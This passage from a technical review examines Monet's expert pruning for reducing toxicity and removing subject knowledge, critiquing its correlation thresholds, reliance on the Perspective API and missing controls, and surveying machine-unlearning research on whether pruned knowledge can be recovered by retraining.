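A question belongs to chemistry or it doesn't, but text can be more or less toxic. For their last pruning experiment, Park and colleagues therefore used a rule that works on a sliding scale. They ran the 1.4B model on toxic prompts and recorded each expert's routing score g together with a toxicity score t between 0 and 1. Then they calculated the Pearson correlation between the two:

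r = Σ (g − ḡ)(t − t̄) / √( Σ (g − ḡ)² × Σ (t − t̄)² )

Here ḡ and t̄ are the averages of the two scores. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall together along a straight line, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Park and colleagues pruned every expert whose correlation exceeded a threshold, again by setting its routing score to zero. They tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

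These thresholds are low. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score explained by a linear relation with the other, which is 4% at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.25% at 0.05. Even the four toxic experts that the paper shows as examples have correlations of only 0.32 to 0.35, which explain 10% to 13% of the variation.

An expert can be active only on toxic text and still have a low correlation with toxicity. Suppose half of all tokens are toxic, and one expert is active only on a particular insult that makes up 1% of the toxic tokens. Its correlation is just 0.07. Another expert, active on 5% of the toxic tokens and 1% of the harmless ones, has a correlation of 0.12. A threshold of 0.1 would prune the second and keep the first. The rule is more likely to prune experts that are often active on toxic text than rare but precise ones.

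### Insults, asterisks and diseases

The printed examples show which tokens activate four of the most strongly correlated experts.

| Heading | Expert | Group | Correlation | Tokens with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiot | 3,400 | 4 | 0.354 | "id" in "idiot" and related words (16 times), "idolatries" and "idolatrous" |
| Damn | 183,238 | 5 | 0.354 | "dam", nearly always in "damn" |
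| Disease | 238,952 | 2 | 0.336 | "disease", "conditions" and the ends of words like "cancers" and "infections" |
| Censorship | 151,489 | 2 | 0.317 | punctuation marks inside words, mostly censored swear words |

The "Idiot" expert is another that responds to the beginning of a word. In one of the two religious examples, the preceding words are "at worst", so an insult would be a reasonable guess.

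The "Damn" expert responds to a swear word, whatever the speaker's attitude. At least nine of its 21 examples are compliments, including one for a lipstick. Three of the 18 examples for the "Censorship" expert aren't swear words, such as "th! e", where a stray exclamation mark interrupts an ordinary word.

The "Disease" expert is the strangest of the four because all 20 of its examples come from text about preventing or treating illness, and none is toxic. Park and colleagues don't explain why its routing score rises with toxicity. The expert may respond weakly to something else in toxic text, which a list of its top tokens wouldn't show. Pruning it could also affect what the model writes about health.

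Timing also limits pruning, because an expert that is active on "id" can only influence what comes after that token. Removing the expert might turn "idiot" into "idol", but it can't stop the model from starting the insult. That would require pruning experts that are active on the preceding words. Whether the correlation rule finds those experts depends on how each token gets its toxicity score, which the paper doesn't explain.

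### Two tests at three thresholds

The first test uses *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 prompts for measuring how readily language models produce toxic text. Park and colleagues used 1,200 prompts from its "challenging" subset, which consistently drew toxic text from older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, as Ko, Chen and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024). Monet generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. The Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

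The table gives two measures for toxic and non-toxic prompts. "Highest score" is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. "Toxic output" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. The last row is the average on the eight general benchmarks.

| Measure | No pruning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
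| Experts pruned | – | 1.0% | 4.1% | 14.4% |
| Highest score, toxic prompts | 0.795 | 0.767 | 0.657 | 0.552 |
| Highest score, non-toxic prompts | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.270 | 0.256 |
| Toxic output, toxic prompts | 0.926 | 0.909 | 0.768 | 0.564 |
| Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Benchmarks | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.478 | 0.467 |

The second test, ToxiGen, has 31,000 prompts and focuses on hate speech, including implicit hate speech without swear words. Its toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities (Li, Chen and colleagues, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025). Monet generated one 30-token continuation per prompt, always choosing the most likely token. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa scored the continuations.

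| Measure | No pruning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pruned | – | 1.4% | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| Score, hateful prompts | 0.642 | 0.643 | 0.504 | 0.430 |
| Score, neutral prompts | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Benchmarks | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.473 | 0.455 |

The strongest evidence for Monet comes from the 0.1 threshold on RealToxicityPrompts, where pruning 4.1% of the experts, about 64,000, makes the model less toxic without measurably reducing its ability. But more than three quarters of the challenging prompts still produce at least one toxic continuation.

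That measure is strict, because one toxic continuation out of 25 is enough to count against a prompt. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, the drop from 0.926 to 0.768 would correspond to a drop from about 10% to about 6% per continuation, a reduction of roughly 40%. This is only a rough estimate, because real prompts differ in how provocative they are.

Removing the experts with the highest correlations has little effect. A threshold of 0.2 removes about 16,000 experts, including all four printed examples, but toxic output falls only from 0.926 to 0.909. On ToxiGen, the same threshold makes no difference. Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing experts with correlations between 0.05 and 0.2, and the paper prints no examples of these.

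Pruning doesn't degrade general performance at the mild settings, as claimed, but it does at the strictest one. Pruning 15.0% of the experts for ToxiGen lowers the 1.4B model's benchmark average by 2.3 points, to 0.455, which is about the same as the unpruned 850M VD model's 0.453.

Park and colleagues label the benchmark average "helpfulness", but multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model writes helpful or even fluent text. The Monet paper doesn't include the usual fluency check from other detoxification studies, in which a larger model calculates the perplexity of the continuations.

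### Missing controls

The same threshold removes a different share of the experts in each of the two tests, so Park and colleagues must have calculated the correlations separately for each test. Their charts for RealToxicityPrompts show correlations measured on that test's own data, and, as with the school subjects, they report no separate prompts for choosing experts. Pruning the experts chosen on RealToxicityPrompts and then testing the model on ToxiGen would show whether the method reduces toxicity in general or only on the prompts used to choose the experts.

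The researchers also report no control that prunes random experts. Removing any 14% of a model's experts could plausibly make its text blander. The 14 runs on school subjects served as controls for one another, but the toxicity runs differ only in how many experts they prune from the same ranking. A control would be easy to add, since the researchers already had a list of history experts, 7.5% of the total. If pruning those left toxicity unchanged, the case for the correlation rule would be much stronger.

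The control matters most at the 0.05 threshold, where some experts may qualify by chance. If the correlations were computed from 1,200 independent measurements, one per prompt, about 4% of the experts unrelated to toxicity would still exceed 0.05, and almost none would exceed 0.1. Using every token gives far more measurements, but tokens from the same prompt aren't independent.

### Milder words or a milder attitude

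The paper prints continuations of five prompts at each threshold. Their toxicity scores range from 0.73 to 0.90 without pruning and from 0.02 to 0.24 at the strictest threshold.

Pruning at the 0.2 threshold mostly changes the vocabulary. In an account of an assault, an obscene verb disappears, but the attacker now kicks and stomps on the victim. The score falls from 0.86 to 0.51. In another example, asterisks replace most of a word that the original spelled out, and the score falls from 0.77 to 0.48. A list of insults loses its coarser entries and gains "thief" and "liar".

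With more pruning, the attitude changes in some of the examples too. The list of insults becomes a half-hearted retraction, and a sweeping insult about men becomes a statement that all men are equal. The account of the assault becomes less severe but stays violent throughout.

The continuation about a sexual sin defines the sin in religious language. It isn't abusive, but it scores 0.75 for toxicity, apparently because it mentions sexual organs. At the strictest threshold, pruning changes the subject to stimulating the brain, and the score drops to 0.08.

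One continuation is printed with the same wording at two thresholds but scores 0.48 at one and 0.52 at the other, and only the higher score would count as toxic.

ToxiGen provides better evidence of a change in the attitudes the text expresses, because hateful text can score high without swearing. The ToxiGen score falls by a third at the strictest threshold, which suggests that pruning affects more than swearing. The drop could also mean that the pruned model more often writes about something other than the group in the prompt.

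A simple baseline would be to apply Ko and colleagues' ban on 403 offensive words to the unpruned Monet. This would help to separate the two effects by showing how much of pruning's benefit a word list could achieve. Ko and colleagues combined the ban with their own detoxification method. On the challenging prompts, the ban lowered the average highest toxicity of a Llama-2 model from 0.426 to 0.178, so vocabulary accounts for much of what Perspective detects. Perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7, which means the text became much less natural.

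### A biased scorer that is about to close

Perspective's errors are well documented. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw's own early evaluation found that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flags African-American English too often, as some academic classifiers do, and misses implicit hate speech that depends on background knowledge.

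Such errors do more harm in this experiment than in an ordinary evaluation, because Park and colleagues appear to have used the same scores to choose the experts and to judge the result. If Perspective rates mentions of gay people as toxic, experts for that subject will correlate with its toxicity scores. Pruning them would make the model less able to write about gay people, but its toxicity score would improve. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity in other work, where researchers used Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the models trained on it. Because Monet has been released, researchers could check whether this happened by sorting the pruned experts by what they respond to.

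Jigsaw has also retrained Perspective over the years without assigning version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore not strictly comparable.

Nobody will be able to repeat this measurement once Perspective closes. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 existing datasets, but a new test of Monet would need scores for 30,000 new continuations. The ToxiGen test isn't affected because it uses its own classifier.

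### How other methods compare

Several methods reduce toxic output in models not designed to be interpretable. Ko and colleagues tested one of these, SASA, with almost the same procedure used for Monet. They used about two million comments with human toxicity ratings to find a boundary in the model's hidden states between toxic and harmless text. As the model writes, SASA raises the probability of tokens that keep the text on the harmless side.

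Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, instead change the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens. Their method, TIDE, adds small random changes to these numbers and measures how each change affects the toxicity of the continuation. It then moves the numbers in the direction that lowers toxicity, and stops once the toxicity score is below 0.5.

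| Method | Model | Tries per prompt | Toxic output before | Toxic output after | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning 4.1% of experts | Monet 1.4B | 25 | 0.926 | 0.768 | none on benchmarks |
| Pruning 14.4% of experts | Monet 1.4B | 25 | 0.926 | 0.564 | 1.1 points on benchmarks |
| SASA | Llama-2 7B | 25 | 0.974 | 0.447 | perplexity up from 5.3 to 7.2 |
| SASA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25 | 0.892 | 0.171 | – |
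| TIDE | GPT-2 Large | 3 | 0.639 | 0.003 | perplexity up from 4.1 to 5.5 |

SASA on Llama-2 is the closest comparison, since neither that model nor Monet was trained to follow instructions. SASA cuts toxic output by 54%, and Monet's strictest pruning cuts it by 39%. TIDE's near-perfect result depends heavily on the setup, because the method optimises the same score that the test measures, and the model gets only three tries with little randomness. Under those conditions, SASA barely helped GPT-2 Large, which Saglam and Kalogerias measured at 0.62 to 0.63 with SASA and 0.639 without it.

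Pruning Monet is therefore a fairly weak way to reduce toxicity, but it lets researchers inspect what they remove and requires no second model or per-prompt search.

Monet's training data may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an ordinary model not much smaller than Monet, on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of data from 4chan, a notoriously offensive forum. They steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. The toxicity scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

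| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

The model that had seen toxic text was more toxic at first, but much easier to correct. Li and colleagues attribute this to superposition. In a model trained on clean text, toxicity is a rare feature and shares its direction with unrelated features, so suppressing it damages them too. With more toxic examples, it gets a more distinct direction. They found the same pattern in a tiny transformer, where a rare feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew.

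The educational web pages that Monet was trained on probably contain little abuse. If Li and colleagues' explanation also applies to experts, Monet had too few examples to form many experts that deal only with toxic speech, which would fit the low correlations. Training a Monet model on data that includes some toxic text would test this, but nobody appears to have done so.

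## Whether pruned knowledge is gone or only out of reach

Pruning lowered Monet's scores on school subjects and programming languages, and made its text less toxic. A low score shows only that the model failed to produce the right answer in that test. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but go undetected by the test. The difference matters most for dangerous knowledge in a model that anyone can download and retrain. Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to make trained models forget chosen material, have developed tests to tell the two apart.

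### What remains of one pruned expert

In HD, pruning expert (i, j) removes only that pair's contribution to the layer's output. Bottom piece i can still combine with the other 511 top pieces, and top piece j with the other 511 bottom pieces, so the layer still uses all 65,536 of the expert's weights.

VD, which Park and colleagues seem to have used for the school subjects, keeps even more, because part of a left half-expert's output, V¹¹ᵢ pᵢ, doesn't depend on its partner. Suppose left half-expert i is active in three pairs with scores of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so that V¹¹ᵢ pᵢ enters the output with a total weight of 0.50. Pruning the first pair lowers the weight to 0.20, so the layer still adds the same vector at 40% of its former strength.

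A half-expert falls out of use only if pruning removes all 512 of its pairs. In Park and colleagues' experiment, group 6 lost the most chemistry experts of any routing group, 6,516. That is enough to disconnect at most 12 of the 1,024 half-experts in a layer, and probably far fewer, since the selection rule doesn't favour removing all of a half-expert's pairs.

Pruning doesn't change the attention steps. If they use the standard four square matrices per layer, they hold about 400 million of the 1.4B model's parameters, which fits the total Park and colleagues report.

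### A strict definition of deletion

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion by asking what would differ if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and a model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, with θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer, the condition is

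I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity gives any information about the other. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

No experiment is needed to see that Monet's pruning fails this test. The pruned model consists of the original weights plus a table of switched-off pairs, so anything that can be learned about Y from θ can still be learned. Writing out the remaining experts as separate networks wouldn't help, because 1,022 of them would each contain a copy of one of the pruned expert's halves. How hard it is to reach the knowledge while the pairs stay switched off is still an open question.

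### Tests for hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger's own test uses retraining:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and apply the unlearning method to all of them.
2. Retrain the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining facts contain no information about the test facts, so any recovered accuracy must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, including RMU, which Farrell and colleagues compared with SAEs. For facts learned in the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

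That figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge was still recovered. If the original model scored 60%, for example, 88% of that would be 52.8%. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so this would be 79% of the original model's margin over guessing.

Two of the methods did much better, with recovery below 35%, on invented birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model. Tests on newly taught facts can therefore make a method look more thorough than it is.

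One of their checks resembles Monet's situation because the knowledge was certain to survive. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

A test that takes less work is to ask the same questions in another form. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that rewording questions or putting five worked examples in the prompt could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. To rise that much, accuracy must have started below 10%. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, which suggests that the model had stopped answering normally. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the model's original performance.

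Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but failure is little evidence that it is gone. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, although suitable prompts can still elicit the knowledge.

### Scores near zero that came back

Retraining can reverse even a total collapse. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied a long series of removal requests targeting scientific abstracts and program code to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then retrained it briefly. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the target material and 65.5% on other material.

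| Unlearning method | Target, unlearned | Target, retrained | Other, unlearned | Other, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, mild | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| Random labels, mild | 0.4 | 80.5 | 0.7 | 65.3 |
| Gradient ascent, aggressive | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Selected weights only | 27.8 | 31.5 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the target text worse, while training on random labels teaches it wrong answers. At mild settings, both methods almost destroyed the model's performance, but retraining restored it completely. At a learning rate ten times higher, gradient ascent permanently damaged all of the model's abilities, not just its knowledge of the target text.

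In the first three rows, retraining used the target material, so the model could have learned some of it from scratch. But Xu and colleagues report that a tenth of the material was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. They also found that after a single removal request, the model's hidden states were nearly identical to the original model's, although accuracy on the target had fallen.

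The method in the last row, which changes only the most influential weights, comes closest to real deletion because most of the knowledge loss persisted after retraining. However, the model was retrained only on unrelated text, which is an easier test to pass, and it still scored 12 points lower on other material afterward.

CodeMonet's near-zero Python score after pruning is therefore no evidence that the knowledge has left the weights.

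The usual ideal for unlearning is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, but matching that model's answers isn't enough either. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, proved that two models that give identical answers can still diverge after one more training step if they represent the inputs differently. They then compared eight unlearning methods on small image classifiers by training a new output layer on top of each model to recognise flowers. This layer reached 90.3% accuracy on the model trained from scratch and between 75.5% and 89.7% on the unlearned models. The features of the best unlearned model were about as far from those of the model trained from scratch as the original model's were.

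Dolgova and colleagues also constructed a case in which a model trained from scratch without a tiny share of the data learns a feature that the original model never had. Pruning can only remove what a model has learned, so a pruned Monet may differ from a Monet trained without chemistry data, even if the pruning removes every trace of chemistry.

### What a test of Monet would have to overcome

The Monet paper reports no retraining, rewording or probing test on a pruned model, and nobody else appears to have published one.

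The closest parallel is *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), which studied models trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations. After the researchers pruned the neurons that represented a concept, further training restored performance. Other neurons took over the concept and came to respond to a mixture of old and new concepts. Judging from its formulas, Monet might recover faster, because pruning leaves the neurons themselves in place and removes only some of their connections. The experiment could prove this prediction wrong.

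Deeb and Roger's test would need more questions, or a larger Monet that knows more to begin with. They estimate its uncertainty at up to 5.5 points with 157 test questions in each of two runs. That is as large as the biggest drop from pruning any school subject, so the test could hardly distinguish full recovery from none.

CodeMonet's performance drops are large enough, but programming is a skill that researchers can't divide into independent facts, because examples of Python loops teach a model something about all Python programs. Researchers could instead measure how much retraining the pruned model needs to recover its Python ability, and compare that with how much training a model that never saw Python needs to reach the same level.

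A failure to recover the pruned knowledge would also be hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger warn that their test may miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model. Pruning might do that, since different facts may depend on different pairs. Retraining on some facts would then not restore the connections that the others need.

### Changes in routing that look like forgetting

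In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, unlearning by further training also changes the router, and *GRIP* (2026) points out that the router may then select different experts. A score could fall because the router no longer selects the experts that hold the knowledge, even if those experts haven't changed. Monet's pruning only stops the router from selecting certain experts and leaves the experts themselves unchanged.

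*GRIP* measures the change on text that the model should still handle well. Its measure, routing stability, compares the sets of experts selected before and after unlearning:

routing stability = (experts in both sets) / (experts in either set)

If a router selects eight experts before and eight after, with six in common, the stability is 6/10 = 0.6.

The same measure could help explain Monet's side effects. Pruning doesn't alter the keys, and the first routing group selects experts before any pruned expert could have affected the hidden state, so its selections stay the same. The other five groups receive a changed hidden state and may select different experts. Part of the damage to biology from pruning chemistry experts could come from these routing changes, and part from losing experts that both subjects use.

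Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that the data to be forgotten often activates a few experts disproportionately. This seems to conflict with the Monet paper, where no expert in OLMoE met the rule for any school subject, but both findings can hold if a set of documents to be forgotten is narrower than a whole subject. Xie and colleagues also observed that these experts may receive little of the text that the model should retain, so ordinary unlearning does little to protect the other knowledge they store. To correct this, they give more weight to retained text that activates those experts.

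### Choosing the location before training

Monet's experts specialise without labels, and researchers look for the relevant ones afterwards. Researchers can instead choose before training where a model will store certain knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which weights learn from which text. The model processes all text normally, but when it learns from text containing that knowledge, a mask blocks some or all of the updates outside a reserved region. The researchers delete that region after training.

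Labelling only part of the target text can be enough. In one model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the hidden state, and unlabelled words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same entry. They call this absorption. Once a region has useful features for a subject, the model also uses them on unlabelled text about that subject, so it is less likely to learn them elsewhere.

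Giving the target its own expert doesn't have the same effect. Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix, in which one expert per layer handles only labelled target text and another handles the rest. The target was children's stories that mention forests or trees. Unless every such story was labelled, removing the target expert improved the model's predictions on those stories, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and from far more text overall.

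After retraining on 64 of these stories, how well gradient routing compared with other methods depended on whether the labels were complete. With complete labels, leaving the stories out of the training data worked best, and gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU after a correction for the general damage gradient routing did. With incomplete labels, gradient routing did better than both RMU and leaving the stories out.

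The pruning targeted virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The table shows how much prediction loss rose compared with the intact model. "After retraining" means after 32 training steps on ordinary text to repair general damage, then 20 on two virology documents.

| Text | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

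At first, deletion hurt performance on ordinary text more than on virology. The lasting difference is real but small, about a ninth of the original rise for virology.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward neurons in every layer. Labelled target text updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they set those weights to zero so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining text, which could include unlabelled target material, updated all the weights.

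One study trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, removed biology, and counted the retraining steps the model needed to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model does.

| Method | Retraining steps |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Biology articles left out of training | 325 |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment left out | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

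By this measure, cutting out the reserved weights was as thorough as never showing the model the articles. The damage to general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute, but for medicine, chemistry and environmental topics it was equivalent to losing 38%. The models are also much smaller than Monet, and Shilov and colleagues tested only prediction loss, because models of this size can't answer difficult biology questions.

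Two of their variants are relevant to Monet's shared parts. In one, all text could update the output weights of the attention and feedforward steps, and those weights stayed in the model after deletion. In the other, all attention weights were shared as well. Both variants gave a worse trade-off between forgetting and retaining than the full method or leaving out the articles. Monet's experts share both kinds of weights, and these experiments suggest that the sharing could leave a good deal of knowledge in the model after pruning.

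Cloud and colleagues suggest that pruned models relearn so quickly because it is very hard to find exactly the parts responsible for a task after training. Monet was meant to make this easier, and its selective drops in performance suggest that it does. But nothing in its training keeps chemistry out of the generalist experts.

The two approaches could be combined. Developers could reserve 8 of the 512 half-experts in each store, or 1.6% of the layer, which is the same share of neurons as in Shilov and colleagues' model. If labelled target text updated only those half-experts, developers could delete their weights instead of switching off pairs. But they would have to choose the subject before training, whereas the current Monet lets them choose one afterwards.
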